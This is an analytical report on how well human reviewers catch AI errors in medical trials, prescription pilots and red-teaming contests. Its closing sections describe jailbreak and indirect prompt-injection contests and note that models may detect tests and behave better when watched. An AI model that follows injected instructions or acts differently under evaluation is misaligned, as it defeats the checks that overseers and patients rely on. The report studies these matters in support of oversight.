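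Training doesn't eliminate the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, they scored about 28 points lower on those cases. Some of the gap may come from losing useful help, because the other physicians received good advice rather than none.

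Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this difficulty by recording each physician's answer before showing the AI's. The 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease and could change their answers after seeing the AI's answer and its sources. In 48 cases the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician abandoned the right answer.

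Citations seem to have made wrong answers more persuasive. When physicians thought that a source supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases. When they saw no such support, they kept it in 23 of 25. These numbers are small, and physicians already persuaded by the AI may have been more likely to see support in its sources. Overall, the AI still helped physicians, leading them to correct 110 wrong answers and change 23 right ones to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

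Other studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they calculate the rate differently. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI answer made pathologists' judgments worse in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate was 10% when the AI was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts dropped a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

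According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), psychologists explain automation bias partly by how people divide their attention, and fluent explanations make language models seem more credible. Close reading rarely finds an error when most drafts are sound, and a wrong draft can be as fluent as a right one. Reviewers may still behave differently in live use than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received an AI's assessment before seeing the patient. Software could not distinguish their notes from those of physicians without AI help. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the test could easily miss an occasional error that a physician adopted.

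### Changes that helped reviewers

Adding reviewers helps if the organisation combines their judgments sensibly. When Jain and colleagues took the majority verdict from an average of 5.5 people per sentence, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6%. This removed about a fifth of the mistakes but took more than five times the work.

When most reviewers miss an error, requiring a majority vote can make detection worse than relying on one reviewer. Suppose three reviewers work independently and each catches a third of the errors, the rate in Biro and colleagues' study. A majority would catch only 26% of the errors. If one objection is enough to hold a draft, the three would catch 70%, but if each wrongly holds 2% of sound drafts, together they would wrongly hold almost 6%. Real reviewers often miss the same errors, so the gain in detection would probably be smaller.

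AI assistance can also help reviewers, depending on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance on the 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was least confident. Showing people search results and quotations from sources raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right but misled people when it was wrong, so it brought no significant overall gain. The best arrangement used the AI's verdicts for the other 85% of sentences and had several people judge the uncertain ones with the evidence. It reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

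Participants in *ComplLLM* also did better with hints than with a direct answer. Short descriptions of signs of toxicity that the first reviewers tended to miss raised accuracy from 49.8% to 60.9%. A stronger model's direct prediction did not help, even though it contained more useful information in theory. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) similarly found that search results helped people detect false AI answers. People also rated the AI lower once they saw its mistakes, which could discourage a company from offering such help.

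Highlighting is less reliable. The students in *HoT* worked faster with highlighted facts, but the highlights tended to make answers look correct. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which visual explanations did not remove the effect of biased AI advice on clinicians.

Warnings about a particular answer seem more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training considered six cases. ChatGPT's recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light warning based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

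| Change | Measure | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of about five people (Jain and colleagues) | Accuracy on all sentences | +5.5 |
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | Accuracy on uncertain sentences | +4.0 |
| Descriptions of missed signs (*ComplLLM*) | Accuracy on toxicity | +11.1 |
| A stronger model's prediction (*ComplLLM*) | Accuracy on toxicity | −1.6 |
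| General accuracy figure and traffic light (trial with 72 physicians) | Diagnostic reasoning score | +7.6 |

These figures come from different tasks, so the table is not a ranking of the methods. None of the figures is a detection rate, and the gains might be larger or smaller for dangerous errors.

A checklist can point reviewers to errors they would not think to look for. Experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) rarely noticed invented citations when they read AI answers without a checklist. One spotted a mistake only because it involved the expert's own name. When given a list of error types, five experts found false citation details. But a longer list takes more time to work through, and no list can cover errors that nobody has anticipated.

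Software can search for errors as a second reader. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, like the missing question about pregnancy. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the result doesn't show how much time people would waste checking harmless passages.

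Practice may improve reviewers' accuracy as much as any tool. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of participants, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, although this may be because less careful people had dropped out. Search results and quotations no longer gave a significant benefit, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than they were without help.

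An organisation can track such changes by hiding known errors among its normal drafts. If reviewers catch 20 of 50, their estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. The experiments described here measured detection with planted errors, but none tested whether reviewers become more alert when they know their daily work contains planted errors.

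## Trials and pilots in which staff supervised a live AI system

In a few trials and pilots, staff supervised an AI system while real patients used it, rather than being tested with planted errors. Researchers counted how often the staff stepped in. All the studies described here come from physical or mental health care.

### Therabot's corrections and safety interventions

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned each person to Therabot or a waiting list. For four weeks, Therabot users received daily reminders to chat, and they could continue using it for another four. Their symptoms improved more than those of people on the waiting list.

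Staff supervising Therabot's conversations intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and made 13 corrections after Therabot replied inappropriately, for example by giving medical advice.

If half of the participants were in the Therabot group and 95% of those used it, about 100 people sent an average of 260 messages each, or 26,000 in total. Staff made 13 corrections, or about one for every 2,000 messages. With so few corrections, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1,200 to one in 3,800. The rate per message also understates the risk to each patient. If each correction involved a different person, about one user in eight received a reply that staff had to correct.

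The 13 corrections probably came after users had read the replies, because staff who checked each reply before delivery would have blocked or rewritten the bad ones. If so, the corrections did not prevent users from seeing the mistakes. How much harm they avoided depends on whether staff reached each user before the user acted on the advice.

Timing matters less for the 15 safety interventions, because a staff member who reads a message about suicide an hour after it is sent may still prevent the worst harm. These interventions are not evidence that Therabot was dangerous, since people with depression may have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot. Staff could see such thoughts in users' chats but had no chats from people on the waiting list for comparison.

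### A physician watching every chat

Google's medical chatbot AMIE, which Vedadi and colleagues had tested with actors, later interviewed real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor.

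A physician watched each chat live through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. The physician had to stop the chat for any of four reasons:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the interaction with the AI
- anything in the conversation that could lead to clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

When the chat ended, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The doctor at the later appointment received the transcript, but in 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors returned, they said they had had no chance to read it.

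The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. If AMIE had interviewed the patients for all 1,452 urgent visits the clinic scheduled during the study, that rate would mean about 44 such chats. After 50 chats the researchers switched to a faster underlying model because replies had become slow. The final system therefore had only 50 chats without a stop, which allows a rate of up to 6%.

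The patients were also safer to interview than the clinic's patients in general, because the researchers excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Two people passed this screening but revealed a pregnancy-related or mental health problem during the chat. The researchers removed both from the study, so they are not among the 100.

AMIE made at least one mistake even though supervisors never stopped a chat. Supervisors spoke up on three occasions, during or just after a chat. One corrected AMIE for telling a patient that a past operation was in the future. Another asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and a third explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The last two suggest that AMIE had left something out or been unclear. Reviewers in other experiments often missed omissions, so these supervisors may have missed some too. They also knew that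 they could correct mistakes a few minutes later, which gave them less reason to interrupt.

Supervisors watching the chats could not have recognised some of AMIE's errors, because they had no test results or specialist's opinion to compare with its list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers established the final diagnosis for 98 patients from their records. AMIE's list had left out that diagnosis in ten cases.

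The study began with a small staged release. The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients, read the transcripts to check that the supervision was working, and then continued without changing the protocol. Ten chats can reveal a broken procedure, but even if all ten are harmless, the true rate of harmful chats could be as high as 26%.

### Automated checks in place of a live reader

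*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) describes a trial in which software checked the replies during use and staff read them only afterwards. The trial compared two versions of Woebot, a self-help chatbot, over two weeks in October and November 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 81 adults to a version that used a language model for some replies and 79 to a version that followed fixed rules.

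In the generative version, software first checked each message for signs that the user might harm themselves or someone else. If it found any, it kept the message from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines. A second check redirected off-topic messages. Clinicians helped write the model's instructions, which prohibited diagnosis and medical advice. Before a reply reached the user, filters checked it for harmful content, banned words and formatting errors.

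Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users with this version and found no violations. After the trial, two members of the research team read each of the 2,207 generated replies participants had received. They again found no diagnosis, medical advice, offensive language or answer to an off-topic question.

They found four replies that broke no rule but were still unwanted. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. In the fourth case, a user said only that they felt hungover, and Woebot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". Someone with a drinking problem could take that as encouragement. A person reading the replies before delivery might have stopped this reply, which contained little that a filter for banned words could detect.

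The safety results were similar for the two versions:

| Safety measure | Generative version | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse events | 0 | 0 |
| Adverse events linked to the chatbot | 0 | 0 |
| Users with one message flagged as concerning | 15 of 81 | 12 of 78 |
| Users with two messages flagged as concerning | 2 of 81 | 1 of 78 |

The flags are based on what users wrote, so they do not measure harm from the chatbot. The trial was also too small to detect a rare injury, and it excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or was planning to.

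Woebot had no violations in 2,207 replies, while Therabot needed 13 corrections, a rate of one per 2,000 messages. These results are compatible with the same underlying rate of mistakes, so they don't show that Woebot's filters worked better. At Therabot's rate, 2,207 replies would need only about one correction, and there would be a 33% chance of needing none.

Woebot's language model also had far fewer chances to make mistakes. Participants had an average of 267 exchanges each with the generative version, but the model wrote only about one reply for every ten exchanges, and the rest used fixed text. Using fixed text throughout would avoid invented advice, but the rules-based version correctly summarised users' problems 69% of the time, compared with 98% for the generative one.

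### Utah's move from approval to sampling

The kind of supervision did not change during the Therabot, AMIE or Woebot trials. Utah is testing whether supervision can be reduced in steps. The state can suspend some of its rules for a company that wants to try an AI product, and in October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

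A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or prescription label. Doctronic's software compares the photo with records in Surescripts, a database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

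Press accounts disagree about when physicians stop checking every case. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from a law firm, describes full review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also puts a 10% sample straight after the first phase. The signed text, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, sets out three phases:

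1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Sampling therefore belongs to the third phase, and both press accounts leave out the 1,000 patients who come before it. A later amendment added the threshold for each class of drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each class now leaves the first phase separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that class and the office has given its approval.

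The amendment made the first phase much stricter. The original list had about 190 drugs, so 250 patients would have provided an average of little more than one case per drug. If most of them had wanted blood pressure tablets, the AI could have started renewing blood thinners on its own after physicians had checked only a few of those renewals. If the new groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will have to check at least 250 prescriptions for each class, or 2,250 in total, before the whole list leaves the first phase.

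Even if 250 prescriptions contained no dangerous errors, the rate of such errors in that group could be as high as 1.2%. The agreement also lists the measures Doctronic must report, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for any of them.

### What 91% agreement measures

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians thought it was right to do so in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in 31%. These percentages give the following picture for every 1,000 requests:

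| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Pass to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious | 87 |

In the second phase, the 65 renewals in the second row would go to the pharmacy before any physician had seen them. Not all of them would be mistakes, because when the first physician wanted more information, such as a recent laboratory result, a second physician looked at the case and usually considered the renewal appropriate. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the AI's recommendations, which leaves about 22 that neither approved.

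The 97% approval rate is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected. The second review could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also checked the 655 renewals that the first accepted, they would probably have objected to some.

According to TechTarget, physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the physician could agree on an unsafe renewal. Automation bias could also raise agreement, since the physicians were reviewing a recommendation the AI had already made. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

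The disagreements do not seem to have been severe. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic's own analyses, which the office passed on, put the risk in the disputed cases at minor to moderate at most. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the state's medical board, adds that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about how the AI's judgment compares with a typical reviewer's, but it doesn't establish that either was right, because physicians who are missing the same records can all make the same mistake.

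Over-caution is the safer kind of error, but a patient whose case goes to a physician unnecessarily may wait longer for a medicine they need. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might also let through some cases the AI was right to hold back. It would also change the system physicians had been checking, so their earlier agreement rate would no longer apply to the one in use. The same problem arose when AMIE's researchers changed models halfway through their study.

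### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it launched. They argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without that check may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

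The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They promised to require consistent safety in the first phase before starting the second, and said they could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

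The reply is a reasonable defence of the first phase if the physicians read carefully. But in Biro and colleagues' experiment, physicians caught only about a third of the serious errors in AI drafts, so having them approve every case is weaker protection than it sounds. The reply is less convincing about the later phases, when the AI would send renewals without prior approval. The American College of Physicians (ACP) focused on that step and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there was "clear, independently validated evidence" that they were safe and effective.

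Critics also wanted Doctronic to obtain patients' full health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted much of their reasoning in its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026). A pharmacy database lists the drugs a patient has collected, but a health record may show falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop one of them. The Office also conceded that this information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the ones Doctronic treats.

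The office still decided not to require records. It noted that busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing history alone. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the service might help most. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and document why patients decline both.

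This argument depends on what the AI replaces. Doctronic may be just as safe as approval by a doctor who barely looks at the file, but it can't take a patient's blood pressure, as a nurse might at an appointment. Neither the memo nor the published results show which of these alternatives is more common among Doctronic's users.

The objections changed the pilot. Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, or butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the memo proposed questions about bleeding before every refill and a physician visit after about 90 days. It also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that denied liability for malpractice.

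Experts had checked the drug list before launch and left flecainide on it. The office proposed removing the drug after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about the list, which they could read without seeing any of the AI's decisions. Checking a system's rules can therefore find problems that reviewers of individual outputs might take months to notice, especially if few patients use the drug.

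In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every refill and Doctronic expected to move to automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot's first term ran until October 2026. No announcement of an extension or a move to the second phase seems to be available.

### Stricter tests for Legion and Nolla

Utah's later agreements are more specific about what an AI must achieve before physicians reduce their oversight. Legion's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

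Utah has approved a pilot in which Nolla's AI can issue a patient's first prescription for acne, not just a renewal. Bruce (2026) reported the approval on 5 October in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI may prescribe only certain creams and gels for mild or moderate acne. The state's "hard stops" require it to refuse or refer some patients, including anyone who is pregnant or under 18. At first, two physicians must independently approve each prescription.

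| Pilot | Approval before release | Review of cases afterwards | Later sampling | Agreement needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, monthly | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | Every prescription, by two physicians, across hundreds of cases | Weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |

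Doctronic's AI would have failed Legion's first test with its 91% agreement rate, and even with the more generous figure of 97%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Doctronic covers many more kinds of drug and "agreement" may not mean the same thing in both pilots. But it shows why the pass mark matters. Without one, officials have to decide whether 91% is good enough after seeing the result, while a company is waiting to expand.

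Legion's AI could pass its first test by luck. To pass, it can have at most four disagreements with physicians in its first 250 requests. If physicians would disagree with it 3% of the time in the long run, it would have a 13% chance of passing. The second test makes a lucky pass much less likely, but by then the prescriptions have already gone to pharmacies.

Two independent physicians should catch more of Nolla's mistakes than one. If each physician caught a third of the mistakes, and the two did not tend to miss the same ones, together they would catch 56%.

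Nolla's agreement also requires the company to return to full physician review after a severe reaction or critical failure. It must stop the AI from prescribing alone and report the event to the state within 24 hours. This makes relaxing review less risky, but only for harms that patients notice and report.

The pilots that Utah announced in October could all eventually run without a person reviewing each case (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). At the same time, the state announced outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), who are to inspect anonymised decisions and test the safeguards so that the evidence no longer comes only from the companies. Officials had already started an independent evaluation of Doctronic, but no results seem to be public yet.

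### What each loosening gives up

Review after release can prevent more harm from a mistaken prescription than from a mistaken chatbot reply, because the patient takes the drug over weeks, while a reply affects the user as soon as they read it. If a physician finds a mistaken 90-day renewal on the third day and reaches the patient, the patient avoids about 97% of the tablets. This works well for a drug that slowly damages the kidneys, but if the first dose causes a dangerous interaction, only approval before release would have helped.

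Sampling removes nearly all of this protection for the individual patient. If physicians check 10% of renewals at the end of each month, a mistaken renewal has a one in ten chance of review, and by then the patient will have been taking the drug for two weeks on average. With a 30-day prescription, sampling would prevent about 5% of the harmful doses if physicians recognised every mistake, and less than 2% if they recognised a third.

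Sampling is meant to find faults that affect many patients, so that the company can fix them. Suppose an update causes mistakes in ten of 1,000 monthly renewals, or 1%. A 10% sample has a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If physicians recognise only a third of the mistakes they see, the chance of discovering the fault that month falls to 29%. A company could improve those odds for the same amount of work by choosing more of the sample from high-risk drugs and patients who take several medicines.

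### No group went without supervision

None of these studies compared a supervised AI system with the same system unsupervised. Therabot's comparison group was on a waiting list. AMIE's study had no comparison group, and neither do Utah's pilots. The Woebot trial compared two kinds of software, and nobody approved individual replies in either. The number of staff interventions therefore shows how many problems people caught, but supervision could have prevented more or less harm than that number suggests.

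The number of harms prevented could be smaller than the number of recorded staff interventions, because someone else might have dealt with the problem. A Therabot user with suicidal thoughts might have called a friend or a helpline, and a pharmacist who receives a doubtful renewal from Doctronic can refer it to a physician. The number could also be larger, because supervision may have effects that nobody records. For example, if physicians keep objecting to one kind of renewal, the company may change the AI, and the later patients who benefit will not appear in the count.

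Supervision can also cause harm if a physician delays a sound prescription renewal and the patient runs out of tablets. A count of corrected errors would not include this harm. The same memo that discusses Doctronic's access to records cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

Researchers would need to keep careful records of an unsupervised group to know what had gone wrong in it. Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues (2026), in *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, surveyed 131 people who had used an AI assistant to understand their medical test results, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. But apart from some initial checks, the researchers neither logged the assistant's answers nor systematically reviewed them for errors, so the study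 cannot show whether any were unsafe. The Woebot researchers avoided this problem by reading every generated reply after the trial.

Utah could run a fair comparison while still reviewing every renewal. Once a group of drugs had qualified for the second phase, the state could randomly assign half of the renewals to approval before release and half to review soon afterwards, then compare how many patients in each half were harmed. The trial would need far more patients than the pilots require. If 1% of renewals harmed a patient under later review and prior approval prevented a third of those harms, the trial would need nearly 12,000 renewals in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

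## Red-teaming before launch: what testers find and what gets fixed

The staff in those trials dealt with an AI's mistakes while patients were already using it. Red-teamers look for faults before launch, so the developer can fix them or hold back the product.

### From a list of harms to a release decision

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an unusually detailed account of the process before chatbots became popular. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe how they paid people to attack the company's experimental chatbots, used the results to build safer versions, and had people attack those too.

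Any red-teaming exercise starts with choosing which harms to test for. Ganguli and colleagues gave testers a few example topics and let them decide what counted as harmful, which can reveal harms that nobody thought to list. Organisers of later competitions have usually set specific targets, which make it easier to agree on whether an attempt succeeded.

The next step is to recruit testers. Anthropic used 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 50 of them made 80% of the attempts, more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Even a large exercise can therefore depend on the ideas of a few dozen people.

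Each tester wrote a plan and then chatted with the AI, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the tester saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Showing two replies gave testers twice as many chances to catch a bad one, and their choices provided thousands of human judgements of which reply was worse.

Testers then rated their own success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations and labelled each with up to two of 20 topics. Agreement between each tester and the three reviewers was modest, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, so a different set of reviewers could produce a noticeably different list of faults.

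A company also has to decide which faults to fix first, and how often each one appears in testing is a poor guide. Discrimination, hate speech and incitement to violence were among the most common topics in Anthropic's sample, while self-harm and child abuse were much rarer. Testers chose their own topics, so these counts partly reflect what came to mind. Fixing faults in order of frequency would leave some of the worst until last. A better ranking would also consider how severe each harm is and how many ordinary users are likely to encounter it.

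To fix the faults, Ganguli and colleagues trained a scoring model on the testers' choices to predict which replies people would find less harmful. They used it in two ways. In *rejection sampling*, the chatbot wrote 16 replies and the system kept only the two with the best scores. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the researchers trained the chatbot itself to write replies that scored well.

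The last steps are to test the repaired system again and decide whether to release it. Companies can also require a test before their own staff use a model. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. This evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. People inside and outside the company also attacked the model's safeguards so that staff could repair the weak points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar sequence, with alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use and further protections for the public release.

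### What the large exercises found

The 2023 DEF CON event, which had at least 2,000 volunteers, was the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Two later competitions published detailed counts of attempts and successes.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break specific rules. The models were working as agents, so they could take actions as well as answer questions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes another contest, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies. Its 464 participants tried to make 13 models carry out 37 forbidden behaviours by tampering with material the models would read.

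| Exercise | Testers | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 | About 35%, by testers' own ratings |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | 3.4% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 464 | 271,588 | 3.2% |

The 2022 testers could count anything bad that the chatbot wrote, while the later contestants had to cause a particular violation, so the drop from 35% to about 3% doesn't show that models became ten times safer. The later rate also depends on the denominator. Contestants in the 2026 study could make several attempts before asking for a verdict, and they asked for one 67,634 times. Their 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all chats but 12.8% of the attempts they submitted.

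A persistent person can get through easily even when the success rate per attempt is low. In a subset of the 2025 data, a single attempt produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on two models outside the contest, so developers can learn about their own products from faults that testers find in a competitor's.

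Most of these contests test products that the public can already use. The 2026 contest, for example, covered the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. The findings can make the next version safer, but they come after the current version's release. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most models to make the comparison fair, so the tested versions may have behaved differently from those people use.

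### The same harm before and after a fix

A company could find out how much harm a repair prevents by measuring the same fault before the repair, after it, and in public use. Companies rarely publish all three figures.

Ganguli and colleagues ran something close to an experiment on repairs. They randomly assigned testers to different chatbots, and the testers did not know which version they were attacking. The simplest repair was to give the chatbot 14 sample conversations in which an assistant behaved well. This had reduced toxic language in the company's earlier tests, which used a fixed set of requests, but it made no discernible difference against live testers, perhaps because people adapt when an attempt fails.

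Rejection sampling worked better. Testers reported less success against these chatbots than against any others, although the researchers thought many of the replies were harmless only because they were evasive. Chatbots trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger, according to the scoring model, but the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The testers' ratings are the better evidence because the researchers had trained these chatbots to score well on that model. Every version still gave some harmful replies.

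A repair can reduce accidental exposure to harmful outputs much more than it reduces deliberate misuse. Suppose it halves the chance that a request produces a harmful picture, from 50% to 25%. Someone who makes one such request by accident is now half as likely to see one. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times to get a harmful picture had a 99.9% chance of succeeding before the repair and has a 94% chance afterwards. A before-and-after figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether most of the harm comes from accidents or from determined users.

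More recent figures often compare one model with the next. In more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The two models differ in many ways, so the figure can't show which fixes helped. There seems to be no comparable figure from public use.

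Williams and colleagues compared test results from before release with results after it. One of OpenAI's standard tests uses "challenging prompts", real requests that led to bad outputs from earlier models. The researchers looked at types of forbidden content whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a new model launched. Challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying ordinary conversations with the new model predicted it correctly 92% of the time. Both percentages come from at most 27 comparisons (nine types of content across three launches), so they are imprecise, but the gap is large.

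The way OpenAI collects challenging prompts may explain part of the failure. Suppose a company saves 1,000 requests that made its old model misbehave, and the new model misbehaves on only 400 of them. That 60% drop overstates the improvement if the new model also fails on requests the old one handled well, because the collection includes none of those. The same problem arises when a company fixes a fault and retests it only with the requests that first revealed it. New attempts by people who haven't seen the fix would be a fairer test.

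### Human testers and automated ones

Software can test far more conversations than people can. Anthropic's crowdworkers completed at least ten conversations an hour, so their 38,961 conversations took at most 3,900 hours. At that speed, people would need up to 130,000 hours to complete the 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed.

The variety of faults that human and automated testing find is harder to compare. Ganguli and colleagues planned to compare the two on the same kinds of harm but left this for later work. A fair comparison would use the same model, budget and judges for both, and count distinct faults instead of successful attempts.

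The 2022 testers found a wide range of harms, from insults to subtle misinformation and advice on cruelty to animals. Reviewers often used the label "Other" because their 20 topics didn't cover everything. The testing still had large gaps. None of the attempts involved harmful computer code, although the models were trained on code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found successful kinds of attack that do not appear in the published attempts.

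Paying crowdworkers by the task made their attempts less varied. Some wrote one request and kept resubmitting it with a word or two changed, which raised the number of attempts without revealing much. The organisers of the 2026 contest removed exact duplicate attacks, but that would not remove near-copies. A company that reports 40,000 attempts may therefore have found far fewer different ways for its product to fail.

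Automated testing can also find faults that nobody was looking for. Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations with GPT-5.1 and had software search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The search found the model using its web browser as a calculator, the only new kind of misbehaviour they identified across the launches they studied. They ran the search after GPT-5.1 was public, so it shows only that the method could have caught the fault before release.

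Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, especially when the test questions are artificial. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified almost all examples from standard coding tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones. If a model behaves better when a conversation looks like a test, results from artificial questions will make it seem safer than it is.

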